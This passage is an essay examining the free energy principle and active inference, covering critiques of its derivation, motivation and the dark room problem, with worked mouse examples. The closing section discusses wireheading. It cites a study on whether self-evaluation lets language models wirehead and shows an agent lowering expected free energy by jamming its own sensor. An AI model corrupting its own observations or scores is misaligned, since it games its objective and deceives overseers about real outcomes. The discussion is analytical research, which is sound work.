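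Friston and colleagues define the mouse's beliefs so that they match the posterior. For each sensory state, the most probable internal state stands for the correct probabilities of the external states. The divergence is then zero by definition, and free energy equals surprisal. They acknowledge that this differs from ordinary variational inference, where the whole task is to reduce the divergence, and they ask whether calling the process inference is just "teleological window-dressing". They reply that the system's most probable path is also the path of a Bayesian filter, a method engineers use to estimate hidden states from a stream of noisy data. This strengthens the comparison with inference, although they call the description of self-organisation as self-evidencing "somewhat poetic".

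*A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) specifies more carefully whose surprise is involved. It defines surprisal as how surprised an observer with a model would be to find the system in a state unlike its usual ones. The observer can be the system itself, but it doesn't have to be. For example, a biologist with a thermometer and a good model of mice could calculate a mouse's surprisal even if the mouse calculated nothing.

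Hohwy still identifies the agent with its model because, as he writes in *Conscious self-evidencing*, the model defines what kind of system an agent is, or "in some sense who they are". A mouse that stopped having a mouse's usual states would no longer be a mouse. This makes it plausible that the model captures what is distinctive about mice, but even a correct model would still only describe the mouse.

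### From "usually" to "ought"

Saying that a mouse expects to be warm can mean that it is usually warm, that its model predicts warmth, or that it is trying to get warm. The free energy argument uses "expect" in all three senses. Hohwy argues that moving from a description to a norm is legitimate because existence itself supplies a standard that a system can fail to meet.

He starts with a puzzle about error. An animal has always reacted to dogs by inferring "dog", and one day it makes the same inference about a sheep. This seems like a mistake, but the animal's concept may have been "dog or sheep" all along, in which case the inference was correct. The animal's past behaviour fits both interpretations, and so does any description of the causes inside it. From such a description we can learn what the animal would do, but not what it should do, which we need to know to call the inference a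 mistake.

The same puzzle arises for goals. If an animal's heart rate rises above its usual level, we could say either that it has departed from its policy of keeping the rate down or that its policy always allowed for a higher rate on this occasion. A teacher could label the correct answers, but then we would have to explain how the animal understands the labels.

Hohwy's solution is to use the posterior as the standard. Bayes' rule determines how much weight a system should give to the evidence and to its prior belief, and the system errs when it gives either one too much or too little. In the worked example, the mouse that feels a chill should be 67% sure that it is in the warm place. If it stays 90% sure, its error is 0.150 nats. The mouse can correct this without knowing the posterior, because lowering free energy brings its beliefs closer to the posterior. Free energy has to fall only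 on average over time, so the mouse can make mistakes along the way.

Hohwy argues that, for a self-organising system, following the rule "minimize free energy" is equivalent to existing. This is his reply to the possible objection that it is another rule, and that we still need to explain what makes it binding. He describes the equivalence as a joint reduction of "would" and "should" to the "is" of existence. He also denies that systems minimize surprise in order to survive, or that some of them evolved the ability to minimize it. In either case, a system could have existed without minimizing surprise, which contradicts his definition.

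The solution clearly defines error once we have settled on a model, but the puzzle about the dog was which model the animal has. The posterior after seeing the sheep depends on whether the model contains the category "dog" or "dog or sheep", and the animal can lower its free energy under either model. In a footnote, Hohwy grants that his account might allow odd concepts like "dog or sheep" if they were useful for minimizing free energy, and that it would be only a partial solution if it ruled out genuine concepts that were not useful in this way.

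Staying alive is also not equivalent to updating beliefs well. Surprisal depends on the sensations and the model, and beliefs affect it only by changing what the mouse does. A mouse with thick fur and a well-placed nest could update its beliefs poorly and still stay warm. Its survival would show that its average surprisal was low, but not that its beliefs were close to what Bayes' rule prescribes.

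The norm that a mouse ought to be warm needs separate support. Suppose a mouse has spent its life in a cold cage and has felt cold 90% of the time. If its own usual states set the standard, feeling cold has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and feeling comfortable has a surprisal of 2.303 nats, so the mouse ought to avoid comfort. The standard could instead come from mice in general. *Multiscale integration* includes an organism's adapted niche, along with its states, traits and behaviour, among the things that make it the kind of organism it is. But then the norm comes from the history of the mice that lived long enough to breed, and Hohwy's argument was supposed to derive it from the existence of the individual.

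## Whether the derivation holds for living things

Critics have questioned whether the proof that everything which persists gathers evidence for a model is mathematically correct, and whether it would apply to animals even if it were. In the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), one of Friston's collaborators recalls finding that the free energy principle was still "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous underpinnings, although Friston had made considerable progress towards supplying them.

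### A boundary at a single moment

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) examines the derivation that Friston published in 2013. The derivation sorts a system's variables into external, sensory, active and internal variables. For a mouse, these might be the temperature of the nest wall, skin temperature, muscle tension and core body temperature. The wall and the body's core affect each other only through the skin and muscles. Friston treated this pattern of influence as a Markov blanket.

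But a Markov blanket also has to make the inside statistically independent of the outside. Suppose a draught chilled the nest ten minutes ago. The skin has since warmed up, but the wall and the core are still cool. If we know only the present state of the skin and muscles, we can still learn something about the wall by measuring the core, because the same draught cooled both.

Biehl and colleagues prove that neither kind of boundary guarantees the other, using systems of four variables that interact linearly and receive random noise. In one system, the internal and external variables never affect each other directly, but by the figures in the paper they still have a correlation of about 0.15 once we know the present state of the boundary. In another, that correlation is zero even though they do affect each other directly.

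Even if a system has both, the derivation has another gap. Friston claimed that the internal variables encode beliefs about the outside, and that the internal and active variables change in ways that lower the free energy of those beliefs. Biehl and colleagues found systems where this is false for any beliefs that depend only on the internal variables. Where such beliefs exist, Friston argued that they must match the posterior, because the divergence between the two has a slope of zero. This is like concluding that a field is at sea level because it is flat. The divergence stays the same whatever the internal variables do, so they don't minimize it, and it can be arbitrarily large. The mouse's "beliefs" about its nest could be badly wrong without violating any of the equations.

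*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, a reply by Friston, Da Costa and Parr, accepts some of the criticisms but denies that any defeats the principle. They say the principle applies only to systems with both kinds of boundary, and admit that early versions didn't make this explicit. Newer versions also identify the beliefs with the most probable internal state for each state of the boundary, instead of the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues agree that this escapes their counterexamples, but they call it a different proposal and question whose beliefs it describes. We can work out the most probable core temperature from the state of the skin and muscles alone, so it can't contain more information about the nest than they do. It is then unclear why we should attribute beliefs about the nest to the core when we could equally attribute them to the skin.

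The claim that remains after this exchange is that if a system has both kinds of boundary and meets some further conditions, we can describe its most probable internal states as tracking its surroundings.

### How many systems meet the conditions

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) asked how often such conditions hold. They studied linear systems with weak interactions and random noise, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. They expect the conditions to fail more often in complex systems, where the inside and the outside are harder to separate.

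When the interactions are very weak, the inside and outside are approximately independent given the boundary. A more accurate calculation shows a small dependence, which disappears only for special arrangements or combinations of interaction strengths.

The derivation also requires that the circulating part of the system's drift not couple the two sides of the boundary. To a first approximation, influences across the boundary must then be equally strong in both directions. By definition, the outside never acts directly on the muscles, so the muscles could never act directly on the outside. Biehl and colleagues had found a similar restriction in one newer version, where influences can pass only along a chain from the outside to the senses, then to the muscles, then to the inside. Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply that such a chain is realistic for a simple cell, whose surface lies between its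 surroundings and its internal skeleton, and that their more general version allows direct action on the world. Aguilera and colleagues answer that similar problems arise for the general version and that its connection to free energy is unclear.

Another objection applies even when a system meets the conditions. The derivation describes an average flow, meaning the average rate at which a variable changes over all the occasions when the boundary is in a given state. This average can be very different from what the system does.

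For example, suppose a mouse's body heat warms its nest, and the mouse gives off less heat when the nest is warm. Let y be the nest's temperature and b the mouse's heat output, both measured as departures from their usual values. Apart from equal amounts of random noise, they change at these rates:

rate of change of y = 2b − y

rate of change of b = −b − y

If we know only that b is 1, our best guess is that y is 0.2. The average flow of y is then 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the nest is already a little too warm and is getting warmer. It later returns to its usual temperature, because the mouse reduces its heat output as the nest warms. If we relied on the average flow, which holds the mouse's heat output fixed, we would wrongly expect the nest to overheat. Aguilera and colleagues give an abstract example with the same reversal.

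By this time, Friston and his co-authors claimed only that systems perform inference on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that the organisms in a population maximize their fitness on average. Even if that were true, we could infer little from it about what a particular organism will do next, because that depends on the organism's own history.

### From states to paths

In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) replies that the critics' derivations are largely correct on two points, and accepts that the usual version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) also grant that Aguilera and colleagues found an ambiguity in the theory, but argue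 that these critics misinterpret surprisal and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, developed a version that doesn't assume a steady state exists. It assigns probabilities to whole histories, or paths, instead of momentary states. The more a path departs from the system's expected rates of change, the higher its surprisal. A mouse pup that gains half a gram a day never returns to yesterday's weight, so its weight has no steady state. But steady growth can still be its most probable path, and a sudden loss of weight would be surprising.

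It also deals with the draught. A Markov blanket now means that the inside and outside are independent once we know the whole history of the boundary. A record of the skin's temperature would show the chill, so we would learn nothing more about the wall by measuring the core. The pattern of influence now does produce a statistical boundary, as long as separate random disturbances affect the inside and the outside and the record goes back far enough. This is a good answer to the first objection from Biehl and colleagues, and it includes the history that Aguilera and colleagues found missing.

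The new version's results apply most directly to systems with no random disturbances, which always follow their most probable path. A mouse does face random disturbances, so it will often depart from that path. The new version also assumes that the rules governing how the system changes stay fixed over the period in question, which should be fairly short.

The path version has better mathematics, but it also gives us less reason to think that gathering model evidence keeps an animal alive. If an animal is in a steady state, its probable states are the ones it keeps returning to. But the most probable path for a mouse that is too cold to shiver is to keep losing heat until it dies. A system can therefore follow its path of lowest surprisal and cease to exist.

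### Animals that don't stay the same

Colombo and Palacios (2021), in *Non-equilibrium thermodynamics and the free energy principle in biology*, discuss the physics Friston relied on in 2013, when he described life as an "inevitable and emergent property" of any ergodic system at steady state that has a Markov blanket. A system is ergodic if its averages over time match averages over many copies of it. Colombo and Palacios point out that concepts like these substantially constrain the study of living things.

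Death makes the derivation's assumptions hard to meet, because the only permanent steady state for an individual mouse is being dead. If a mouse has a one in 500 chance of dying each day, it has a 48% chance of being alive after a year and less than a 0.1% chance after ten years. A defender could get a stable description of living mice by calculating the probabilities only for the period when the mouse is alive. That description couldn't explain why those mice survive, because the defender chose to leave out the dead ones.

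Aguilera and colleagues cite Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer for the view that the free energy principle is incompatible with the enactive approach, because that approach emphasizes the history of living systems. Enactivists distinguish an organism's structure, meaning its parts and how they are connected, from its organization, meaning the network of processes that keeps producing those parts. As a mouse grows, learns and ages, it replaces its skin cells and its brain changes, but the network continues. On this view, the organization persists, and the structure doesn't have to remain in any fixed set of states. The organism also produces its own boundary, whereas a Markov blanket is a set of variables that satisfies a statistical condition.

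The path version can handle some of these changes by separating fast processes from slow ones. A mouse regulates its temperature over minutes and learns its way around over days, so we can treat what it has learned as fixed while we study its temperature. This works as long as the slow changes only adjust the rules governing the fast processes. It is harder to apply when an animal changes into something with different parts and behaviour.

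Metamorphosis is a good test of the derivation. Suppose an insect spends 30 days as a caterpillar, 10 as a pupa and 10 as a moth. If we use these proportions as its model, being a caterpillar has a probability of 60% and a surprisal of 0.51 nats, while each of the other stages has a probability of 20% and a surprisal of 1.61 nats. The insect's average surprisal over its life is 0.95 nats. Under the same model, an insect that remained a caterpillar would average 0.51 nats, so a rule to minimize surprisal would favour remaining a caterpillar over becoming a moth.

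The path version gets this case right. Remaining a caterpillar for 50 days is an improbable path for this species, even though being a caterpillar is the most probable state. But we know this from watching other members of the species. We could not tell from a young caterpillar's own past that it would probably grow wings.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) argue, more fundamentally, that the principle assumes a predefined space of possible states, which doesn't suit biological organization because living systems can reorganize themselves in ways nobody could list beforehand. The objection is weaker for metamorphosis, since biologists already know what a moth is and could include its wings in the list of variables. It is more serious for evolution, because before winged insects existed, nobody could have used a record of usual paths to assign a probability to flight.

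### Metabolism

Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* disputes the assumption that survival means staying the same. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, the free energy principle's central claim is that a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. According to New Books Network's summary, Nave argues that theories explaining purposive behaviour as the maintenance of stability are inadequate for organisms, because organisms are inherently unstable and produce themselves through metabolism.

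A thermostat that has been off for a month is still a thermostat, but a mouse whose metabolism stops for an hour is dead, because its parts last only while the mouse keeps repairing and replacing them. Enactivists call this precariousness. In an interview for The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, Nave proposes that "constraint closure" may be fundamental to understanding minds. In theoretical biology, a constraint is a structure that directs a process without being used up by it, as blood vessels direct the flow of blood. Closure means that an organism's constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. For example, the vessels bring the heart oxygen, and the heart pumps the blood that nourishes the vessels' walls.

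If a mouse stays alive by keeping its metabolism going, its usual states are a result of that process and not its goal. A starving mouse may go into torpor, letting its temperature fall far below 37°C to save energy. It gives up one of its most stable states to keep its metabolism going.

A defender of the principle can reply that low temperatures are normal for a starving mouse, so the correct model would assign them a high probability when there is no food. Hohwy's distinction between principles and process theories supports this reply, since metabolism could be the means by which mice minimize free energy. But we would have to study the mouse's metabolism to find out which temperatures the model should treat as probable, and when. The principle could still describe a mouse, but physiology would explain why mice are usually in those states. That leaves little support for Hohwy's claim that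 a mouse's existence consists in self-evidencing.

### When the usual state is a bad one

Even if we knew an animal's usual states or paths exactly, we would need a further argument to show that it acts in order to bring them about. Friston and colleagues say we can interpret a system's most probable paths as its "preferred" ones. This interpretation is often harmless when the system is a healthy mouse, because the mouse is usually warm, tries to be warm, and benefits from being warm.

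The three differ in a mouse with a chronic lung disease. The mouse is short of breath most of the time, but it breathes harder to get more air, so it acts to get out of one of its usual states.

If we say that the relevant model describes healthy mice and that the sick mouse is failing to match it, we have to decide which mice set the standard, as we did with the mouse raised in a cold cage. Mice of the db/db laboratory strain become obese and diabetic because of a genetic mutation. Suppose their blood sugar follows a bell curve with a mean of 25 units and a standard deviation of 5, and a healthy mouse has a level of 8. Under a model of the strain, the healthy level has a surprisal 5.8 nats higher than the average level. A successful treatment would therefore move a mouse into a very surprising state under that model, but bring it back to normal under a model of mice in general. We prefer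 the second model because we already know that diabetes harms mice, which we could not have learned from either set of frequencies.

Nave's account does better here. It implies that diabetes is bad for a mouse because the disease damages the vessels and organs that keep the mouse alive, however many mice have it. But this doesn't mean the mouse is trying to lower its blood sugar, because an animal can need something without having any process that aims at it.

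We could find out what the mouse is aiming at by changing its circumstances and seeing what it does. If the breathless mouse learns to press a lever that supplies oxygen, and stops pressing when it has enough, we have evidence that it has a target level of oxygen. A defender of the derivation could call this target an expectation and say that the mouse acts to reduce the gap between the target and its input. That is a reasonable theory of control, but "expectation" no longer means what usually happens to the mouse.

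Biehl and colleagues say their mathematical objections don't affect models in which researchers assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy. We can ask whether a real mouse works this way, but we can't answer that just from the fact that it exists.

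## Acting so that predictions come true

A mouse that feels colder than it expects can either revise its prediction or walk back to the nest. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief ought to fit the world, so we correct it when it doesn't. With a desire, we try to change the world instead, as when a thirsty person looks for water.

Active inference uses predictions for both jobs, so it has to explain why an agent sometimes keeps a prediction that its senses contradict and acts until the prediction comes true. An agent could do this by altering its surroundings or even by interfering with its own senses, but the simplest case is moving part of the body.

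### How an arm moves

Hohwy follows Friston in holding that the brain moves the body by sending predictions rather than, as on the traditional view, commands that specify how the muscles should contract. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the proprioceptive input it would receive if the arm were rising. Proprioception is the sense of the body's position and movement, and it relies partly on stretch receptors in the muscles. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, where it meets the signals from those receptors. The two don't match, because the arm hasn't moved yet. A reflex arc, a simple loop from the receptors through the spinal cord to the muscles, then moves the arm until they do.

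But the brain could also remove the error by giving up the prediction. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that the arm is rising, and the receptors signal that the arm is still. If the brain treats the signal as reliable, it might expect that signal 99% of the time when the arm is still and 1% of the time when it is rising. By Bayes' rule, its confidence that the arm is rising then falls to about 8%. The brain correctly concludes that the arm isn't moving, and the arm stays where it is.

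Now suppose the brain lowers the precision of the current signal, so that it expects the signal 55% of the time from a still arm and 45% of the time from a rising one. Its confidence that the arm is rising falls only to 88%. The prediction lasts long enough for the reflex arc to carry it out, and the new signals from the moving arm confirm it. This means an agent must briefly hold a false belief about what its body is doing in order to move.

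Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) point out in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that an agent ignoring its senses in order to move will also fail to notice what other things are doing to its body. The reduction in precision, known as sensory attenuation, therefore has to be temporary.

Hohwy argues that precision drops because the world keeps changing. An agent that stays put and keeps sampling the same signal should expect that signal to become less reliable. It can keep its prediction error low for a while by revising its beliefs, but in the long run the error will rise if it doesn't act. This gives the agent a general reason to move eventually. It is less clear how a gradual loss of trust in old signals would make someone reach for a cup at a particular moment.

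### Why people can't tickle themselves

Hohwy derives a testable prediction from this account. Whenever people act, their brains should give less weight to incoming proprioceptive signals. This reduction should be global, affecting more than the sensations the movement produces. His main evidence is that people can't easily tickle themselves.

*Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes an experiment in which Weiskrantz and colleagues used a tickling apparatus to compare three conditions. In the first, participants moved the apparatus themselves. In the second, their hands moved with it but they did not drive the movement, so they had the proprioceptive feedback without the motor command. In the third, another person did the tickling. Participants found the tickling least effective when they did it themselves and most effective when another person did it, with the passive condition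 in between.

Hohwy would expect this result in the active condition, but an older theory also explains it. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* sets out that theory, in which the brain uses its own motor signals to predict the touch and cancels the predicted sensation. This doesn't require a general loss of precision. Both theories have trouble explaining the passive condition, because the participants had no movement to initiate and sent no motor command, yet the touch still tickled less than another person's did. Perhaps just knowing where the touch would come made it tickle less, as Darwin thought.

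Hohwy also cites an experiment he ran with Van Doorn and others. Participants given the illusion of having swapped bodies with another person still couldn't tickle themselves. If the effect depended on predicting the touch accurately, we might expect such a strange illusion to weaken it.

*The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* provides more direct evidence for a broad effect. When participants made tickling movements while someone else tickled them, they rated the other person's tickling as less ticklish and took longer to laugh or cry out. Cancelling only the sensations of their own movement wouldn't explain this. But the ratings fell most when the participants' movements produced a touch, and the delay was longest when they touched themselves on the side of the body being tickled. So the attenuation is broader than the older theory implies, but it may not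 be as global as Hohwy predicts. The study also measured responses to touch, whereas the mechanism requires the brain to discount signals about the arm's position just before the arm moves.

Simulations show that the mechanism could work. In *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, the modellers gave a simulated agent strong sensory attenuation and a prior belief that it would briefly exert a force, and the agent then exerted it. The modellers set the attenuation themselves, so the result doesn't show whether brains work this way.

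### Choosing a plan

Hohwy applies the same idea to longer actions. Someone who intends to visit a museum predicts the sights and sounds of being there. They could make this prediction come true in many ways, and would expect different sensory input from each, such as trees and joggers on the route through the park or cars and shoppers on the main road. Such a plan is called a policy. On Hohwy's account, the agent ranks policies by how efficiently they would reduce prediction error over the long run.

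Because a plan concerns sensations that haven't happened yet, the agent cannot score it with ordinary free energy. It uses expected free energy, which we can write as

G(π) = D[ q(s | π) ‖ p(s | m) ] + Σ q(h | π) × H[ p(s | h, m) ]

Here π is the policy, s is a future sensation, and h is a future hidden state. The probabilities q(s | π) and q(h | π) are the agent's forecast of what it will sense and what state the world will be in if it follows the policy. The probabilities p(s | m) represent the agent's preferences and are higher for the sensations it prefers.

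The first term is risk, the divergence between what the agent forecasts and what it prefers. The second term is ambiguity. H is entropy, so H[ p(s | h, m) ] measures how uncertain the sensation would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. The sum averages this uncertainty over the states the agent expects to encounter.

Suppose a mouse is sitting in a cold, dark burrow. It prefers comfort to chill, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it stays, it will certainly be chilly. It could go back to its old nest, which has a 50% chance of still being there, and be comfortable if it is and chilly if it isn't. Or it could sit in a draughty gap in a wall, where it would be comfortable half the time and chilly the other half, whether or not the nest is still there.

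| Policy | Probability of comfort | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the burrow | 0% | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
| Visit the nest | 50% | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| Sit in the gap | 50% | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |

The mouse should visit the nest. The nest and the gap offer the same chance of comfort, but the mouse would learn something only from what it felt at the nest.

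Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, divide expected free energy differently, into an instrumental part that favours preferred outcomes and an epistemic part that favours information. In the example, both divisions give the same totals. The average surprisal of the mouse's sensations, measured against its preferences, is 1.204 nats for both the nest and the gap, so average surprisal alone doesn't distinguish between them. Visiting the nest would also give the mouse 0.693 nats of information, which reduces the nest's expected free energy to 0.511 nats. Seth and colleagues say that the epistemic part arises naturally from the mathematics when an agent plans ahead. But the information would lower the mouse's later surprisal only if it helped the mouse make better choices, whereas it lowers expected free energy either way.

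### Wanting and believing

We usually explain an action by citing a belief and a desire. As Sun and Firestone (2020) put it in *The Dark Room Problem*, someone drinks because they want to quench their thirst and believe that water will do it, and neither state alone would explain the drinking. Active inference replaces the pair with a prediction. The thirsty person predicts that they are drinking, and then drinks to make the prediction true. But they could also remove the prediction error by predicting that they will stay thirsty, which takes less effort than finding water.

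A defender could answer that some predictions are impossible to revise. Sun and Firestone reply with an argument from the philosopher Colin Klein, whose paper *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) is one of the main criticisms of predictive accounts of motivation. People do go without water if they learn that it is unsafe, or if they are fasting or on hunger strike, and they seem to do so by revising their predictions about what they will do when thirsty. We could add these exceptions to the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. With enough exceptions, the prediction would only describe how people behave.

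Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that goals and predictions are not essentially different. How a prediction functions depends on its precision, which can change. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than expectations about the body. A child who wants to be brilliant at mathematics may discover that she isn't very good at it and lower her expectations. On their view, what had worked like a goal now works like a belief.

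This is a reasonable account of the hunger striker, but being confident of something isn't the same as wanting it. In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone describe someone who predicts, from experience, that they will drink too much on an evening out, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If people act to make their confident predictions come true, this person should drink all the more. People who expect a stock market crash don't usually try to cause one either.

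Expected free energy can deal with the drinker because it contains two sets of probabilities. The forecast, q(s | π), makes heavy drinking likely if the drinker takes no precautions. The preferences, p(s | m), make a moderate evening likely. The precautions reduce the divergence between the two, so the drinker should take them. But this solution restores the distinction that the theory was supposed to remove, between what the drinker thinks will happen (the forecast) and what the drinker wants to happen (the preferences). We can write both as probabilities, but the drinker doesn't predict a moderate evening in the ordinary sense. Klein's objection therefore counts against the claim that a desire is just a prediction, but not against the mathematics.

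### The dark room

People and other animals don't look for a dark, silent room and stay there, but it seems that an agent whose only aim is to minimize surprise should, since nothing unpredictable would happen to it there. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it sought only to minimize its total prediction error, weighted by precision.

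Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed the problem in 2012, in a paper written as a conversation. The standard reply is that surprise always depends on a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains this by distinguishing the entropy of an agent's states as such from their long-term surprise given a model. Any unchanging room keeps the entropy low, but an animal whose model makes light, food and company probable will find a dark, empty room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find a dark room surprising.

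The mouse in the burrow illustrates the reply. It knows that it will be chilly if it stays, so its future there is perfectly predictable, but staying has the highest expected free energy of the three policies. This result depends entirely on the mouse's preferences. If we reverse them, so that chill has a probability of 0.9, staying scores 0.105 and becomes the best policy. In the 2012 conversation quoted in *The Problems with Prediction*, Thornton objected that if we may give agents any model we like, the hypothesis seems to be true by definition. Friston answered that "the tautology here is deliberate", and compared free energy to adaptive fitness.

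Another common reply is that anyone who stayed in the room would get hungry. Klein, as Sun and Firestone quote him, answers that hunger is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." This shows that "predict" has two meanings in the debate. The person in the room forecasts hunger, but hunger isn't among the preferences in their model. A defender can say that hunger remains surprising relative to those preferences even when the person sees it coming. This is consistent, but it again relies on preferences to explain why the person leaves the room.

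Hohwy's account of movement offers a way out that seems not to need them. If signals become less reliable the longer an agent stays put, the dark room reduces error only for a while, and the agent will eventually do better by leaving. Leaving is sensible in most real environments. But the idea that signals deteriorate is itself an expectation about the world, and a good Bayesian who spent years in a room where nothing changed would gradually give it up. Reducing error in the long run can also be too slow. In a letter posted online, Klein (2020, *Predictive Processing*) points out that getting the answer in the long run is no good when a lion is approaching.

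Seth and colleagues rely on curiosity. They argue that an agent has to learn about the world to minimize surprise over a long period, so it will leave the room even if this temporarily increases its prediction error. We can test the argument on the mouse by removing its preferences, giving comfort and chill a probability of 0.5 each. Staying in the burrow and sitting in the gap now score 0.693 each, and visiting the nest scores zero, so the mouse leaves the burrow just to find out whether the nest is still there. Curiosity can therefore get an agent out of a dark room even without a built-in preference for being elsewhere.

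But once the mouse has found out, it has nothing left to learn. If the nest is there, the nest, the burrow and the gap all score 0.693, so the mouse has no reason to choose one over another. Sun and Firestone make a similar point about people, who replay favourite songs and reread poems they know well. A terminally ill patient may finally take the trip of a lifetime, with little time left to use anything learned from it. They also complain that Seth and colleagues never specify how long the long run is. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail, but say that the free energy principle is a framework, valuable for the testable hypotheses it generates.

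Van de Cruys and colleagues instead rely on optimism. An animal's model may predict adequate glucose throughout a famine, which keeps the animal looking for food. This is an improvement on the idea that animals prefer whatever they are used to. Gershman and Daw, quoted in *The Problems with Prediction*, ask whether someone who has been poor all their life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unusual for them. A person with an optimistic model would accept the ticket.

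Sun and Firestone test this reply with a "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip for nutrients, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent that expected only a healthy body should be happy to stay there forever, but most people would want to leave. If we say that people also expect to see their friends and go hiking, we have to explain what makes these predictions optimistic. Sun and Firestone answer that an optimistic prediction is roughly one that we will get what we want. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, so we would need to know the ascetic's desires to know which predictions to put in the model.

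One could give up the claim that minimizing surprise is the only motive. *The Problems with Prediction* considers a mixed theory, in which some processes seek rewards by trial and error without a model of the world. This solves the dark room problem immediately, but it also gives up the single explanation of perception and action that first attracted many people to the theory.

### Explaining behaviour or building it in

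Sun and Firestone compare explaining behaviour by people's predictions about themselves with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. To explain why people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them, Skinner said that they reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that reinforcement then explains nothing, because one could say the same of anything people do. Likewise, we could say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

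Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that ordinary psychology has the same problem, since it is no more informative to say that people give to charity because they want to act charitably. They add that their theory can go further and explain how people acquire goals, for example by repeating an action until it becomes a habit or by adopting their parents' expectations. They say that once we specify an organism's body, environment and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

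The comparison with ordinary psychology is fair, and an account of how goals develop would be progress. But much depends on how we find out what the initial expectations are. We could estimate the temperature the mouse prefers by measuring when it starts to shiver, and then predict when it will leave a cold burrow. If the prediction succeeded, the preference would help explain why the mouse left, because we would have had evidence for the preference before we saw the mouse leave. If our only evidence that people expect to give to charity is that they do give, we have built the behaviour into the prior.

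Even a correct prediction of when the mouse leaves wouldn't show that its brain calculates expected free energy. A simple circuit that makes the mouse walk when its skin is cold might produce the same timing. Klein makes the general point in his letter that a model can capture a phenomenon with great mathematical precision without identifying the mechanism behind it, and that real brains have to work within limits of space, speed and energy.

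## Whether such an agent would tamper with its own senses

A cold mouse could feel warm without going back to its nest if it could make the receptors in its skin signal comfort at any temperature. Similarly, an agent scored on how well its observations match its predictions can improve its score by corrupting the observations. AI researchers call this wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of going after food.

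### The crooked scientist

In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, Bruineberg describes someone standing under a shower that is too hot. If the brain only inferred the causes of its input, it would correctly conclude that the water was too hot, and every further experiment would confirm this while the person got burned. To avoid this, the brain has to treat being burned as extremely unlikely even while it is happening, and adjust the water temperature until the input fits the theory that the shower is comfortable. Bruineberg and his colleagues had already argued that such a brain is a "crooked scientist", because it is committed in advance to the theory "I am alive" and manipulates the world to keep that theory true.

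But turning down the tap does make the water comfortable. A scientist who did this would be biased about which result to produce, but the result would be real. Numbing the skin would be closer to fraud, because the person would feel comfortable while the water still burned them.

Bruineberg's account can separate the two cases because it distinguishes the states an animal has to occupy to stay alive from the brain's estimate of those states. Embodied surprisal, his term for surprisal measured against the real requirements, falls only if the animal's condition improves. Turning down the tap lowers both embodied surprisal and the free energy that the brain can evaluate, while numbing the skin lowers only the free energy. His argument assumes that the brain's estimate of what the animal needs is accurate enough for regulation to work, but a numb bather can still get burned even if their brain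 estimates those needs perfectly.

The general theory doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its own senses. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) describes agents that predict their own behaviour, check the predictions against their senses and so "author their own sensorium". It compares them to animals that build their own niches, but the phrase would equally describe an agent that jams its own receptors.

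### Jamming the sensor

We can work out when tampering is advantageous by returning to the mouse that can be in a warm place or a cold one. As before, we assume for illustration that the mouse feels comfortable 80% of the time in the warm place and 10% of the time in the cold place, and that its model gives the warm place a probability of 90%. Now suppose the mouse can also jam its sensor so that it always reads "comfortable".

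Much of the literature defines preferences over observations. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), for example, the agent plans how to get the sensory outcomes it prefers. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) also uses preferred observations, and links them to the states that a self-regulating system must stay in to persist. We therefore define the mouse's preferences over observations too, using the probabilities its model gives them, 73% for comfort and 27% for chill.

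If the mouse goes to the warm place with a working sensor, it expects to read "comfortable" 80% of the time. This is close to the 73% it prefers, so the risk is only 0.013 nats. But the sensor is noisy even when the mouse knows where it is, which adds 0.500 nats of ambiguity and brings the expected free energy to 0.514. If the mouse stays in the cold and jams the sensor, it is certain to read "comfortable". The risk is then −ln 0.73, or 0.315, and there is no ambiguity, so the expected free energy is also 0.315. Lower expected free energy is better, so the mouse should stay in the cold and jam its sensor.

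Preferences can also be about hidden states, as Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. The risk then compares the places where the mouse expects to be with the places where it prefers to be:

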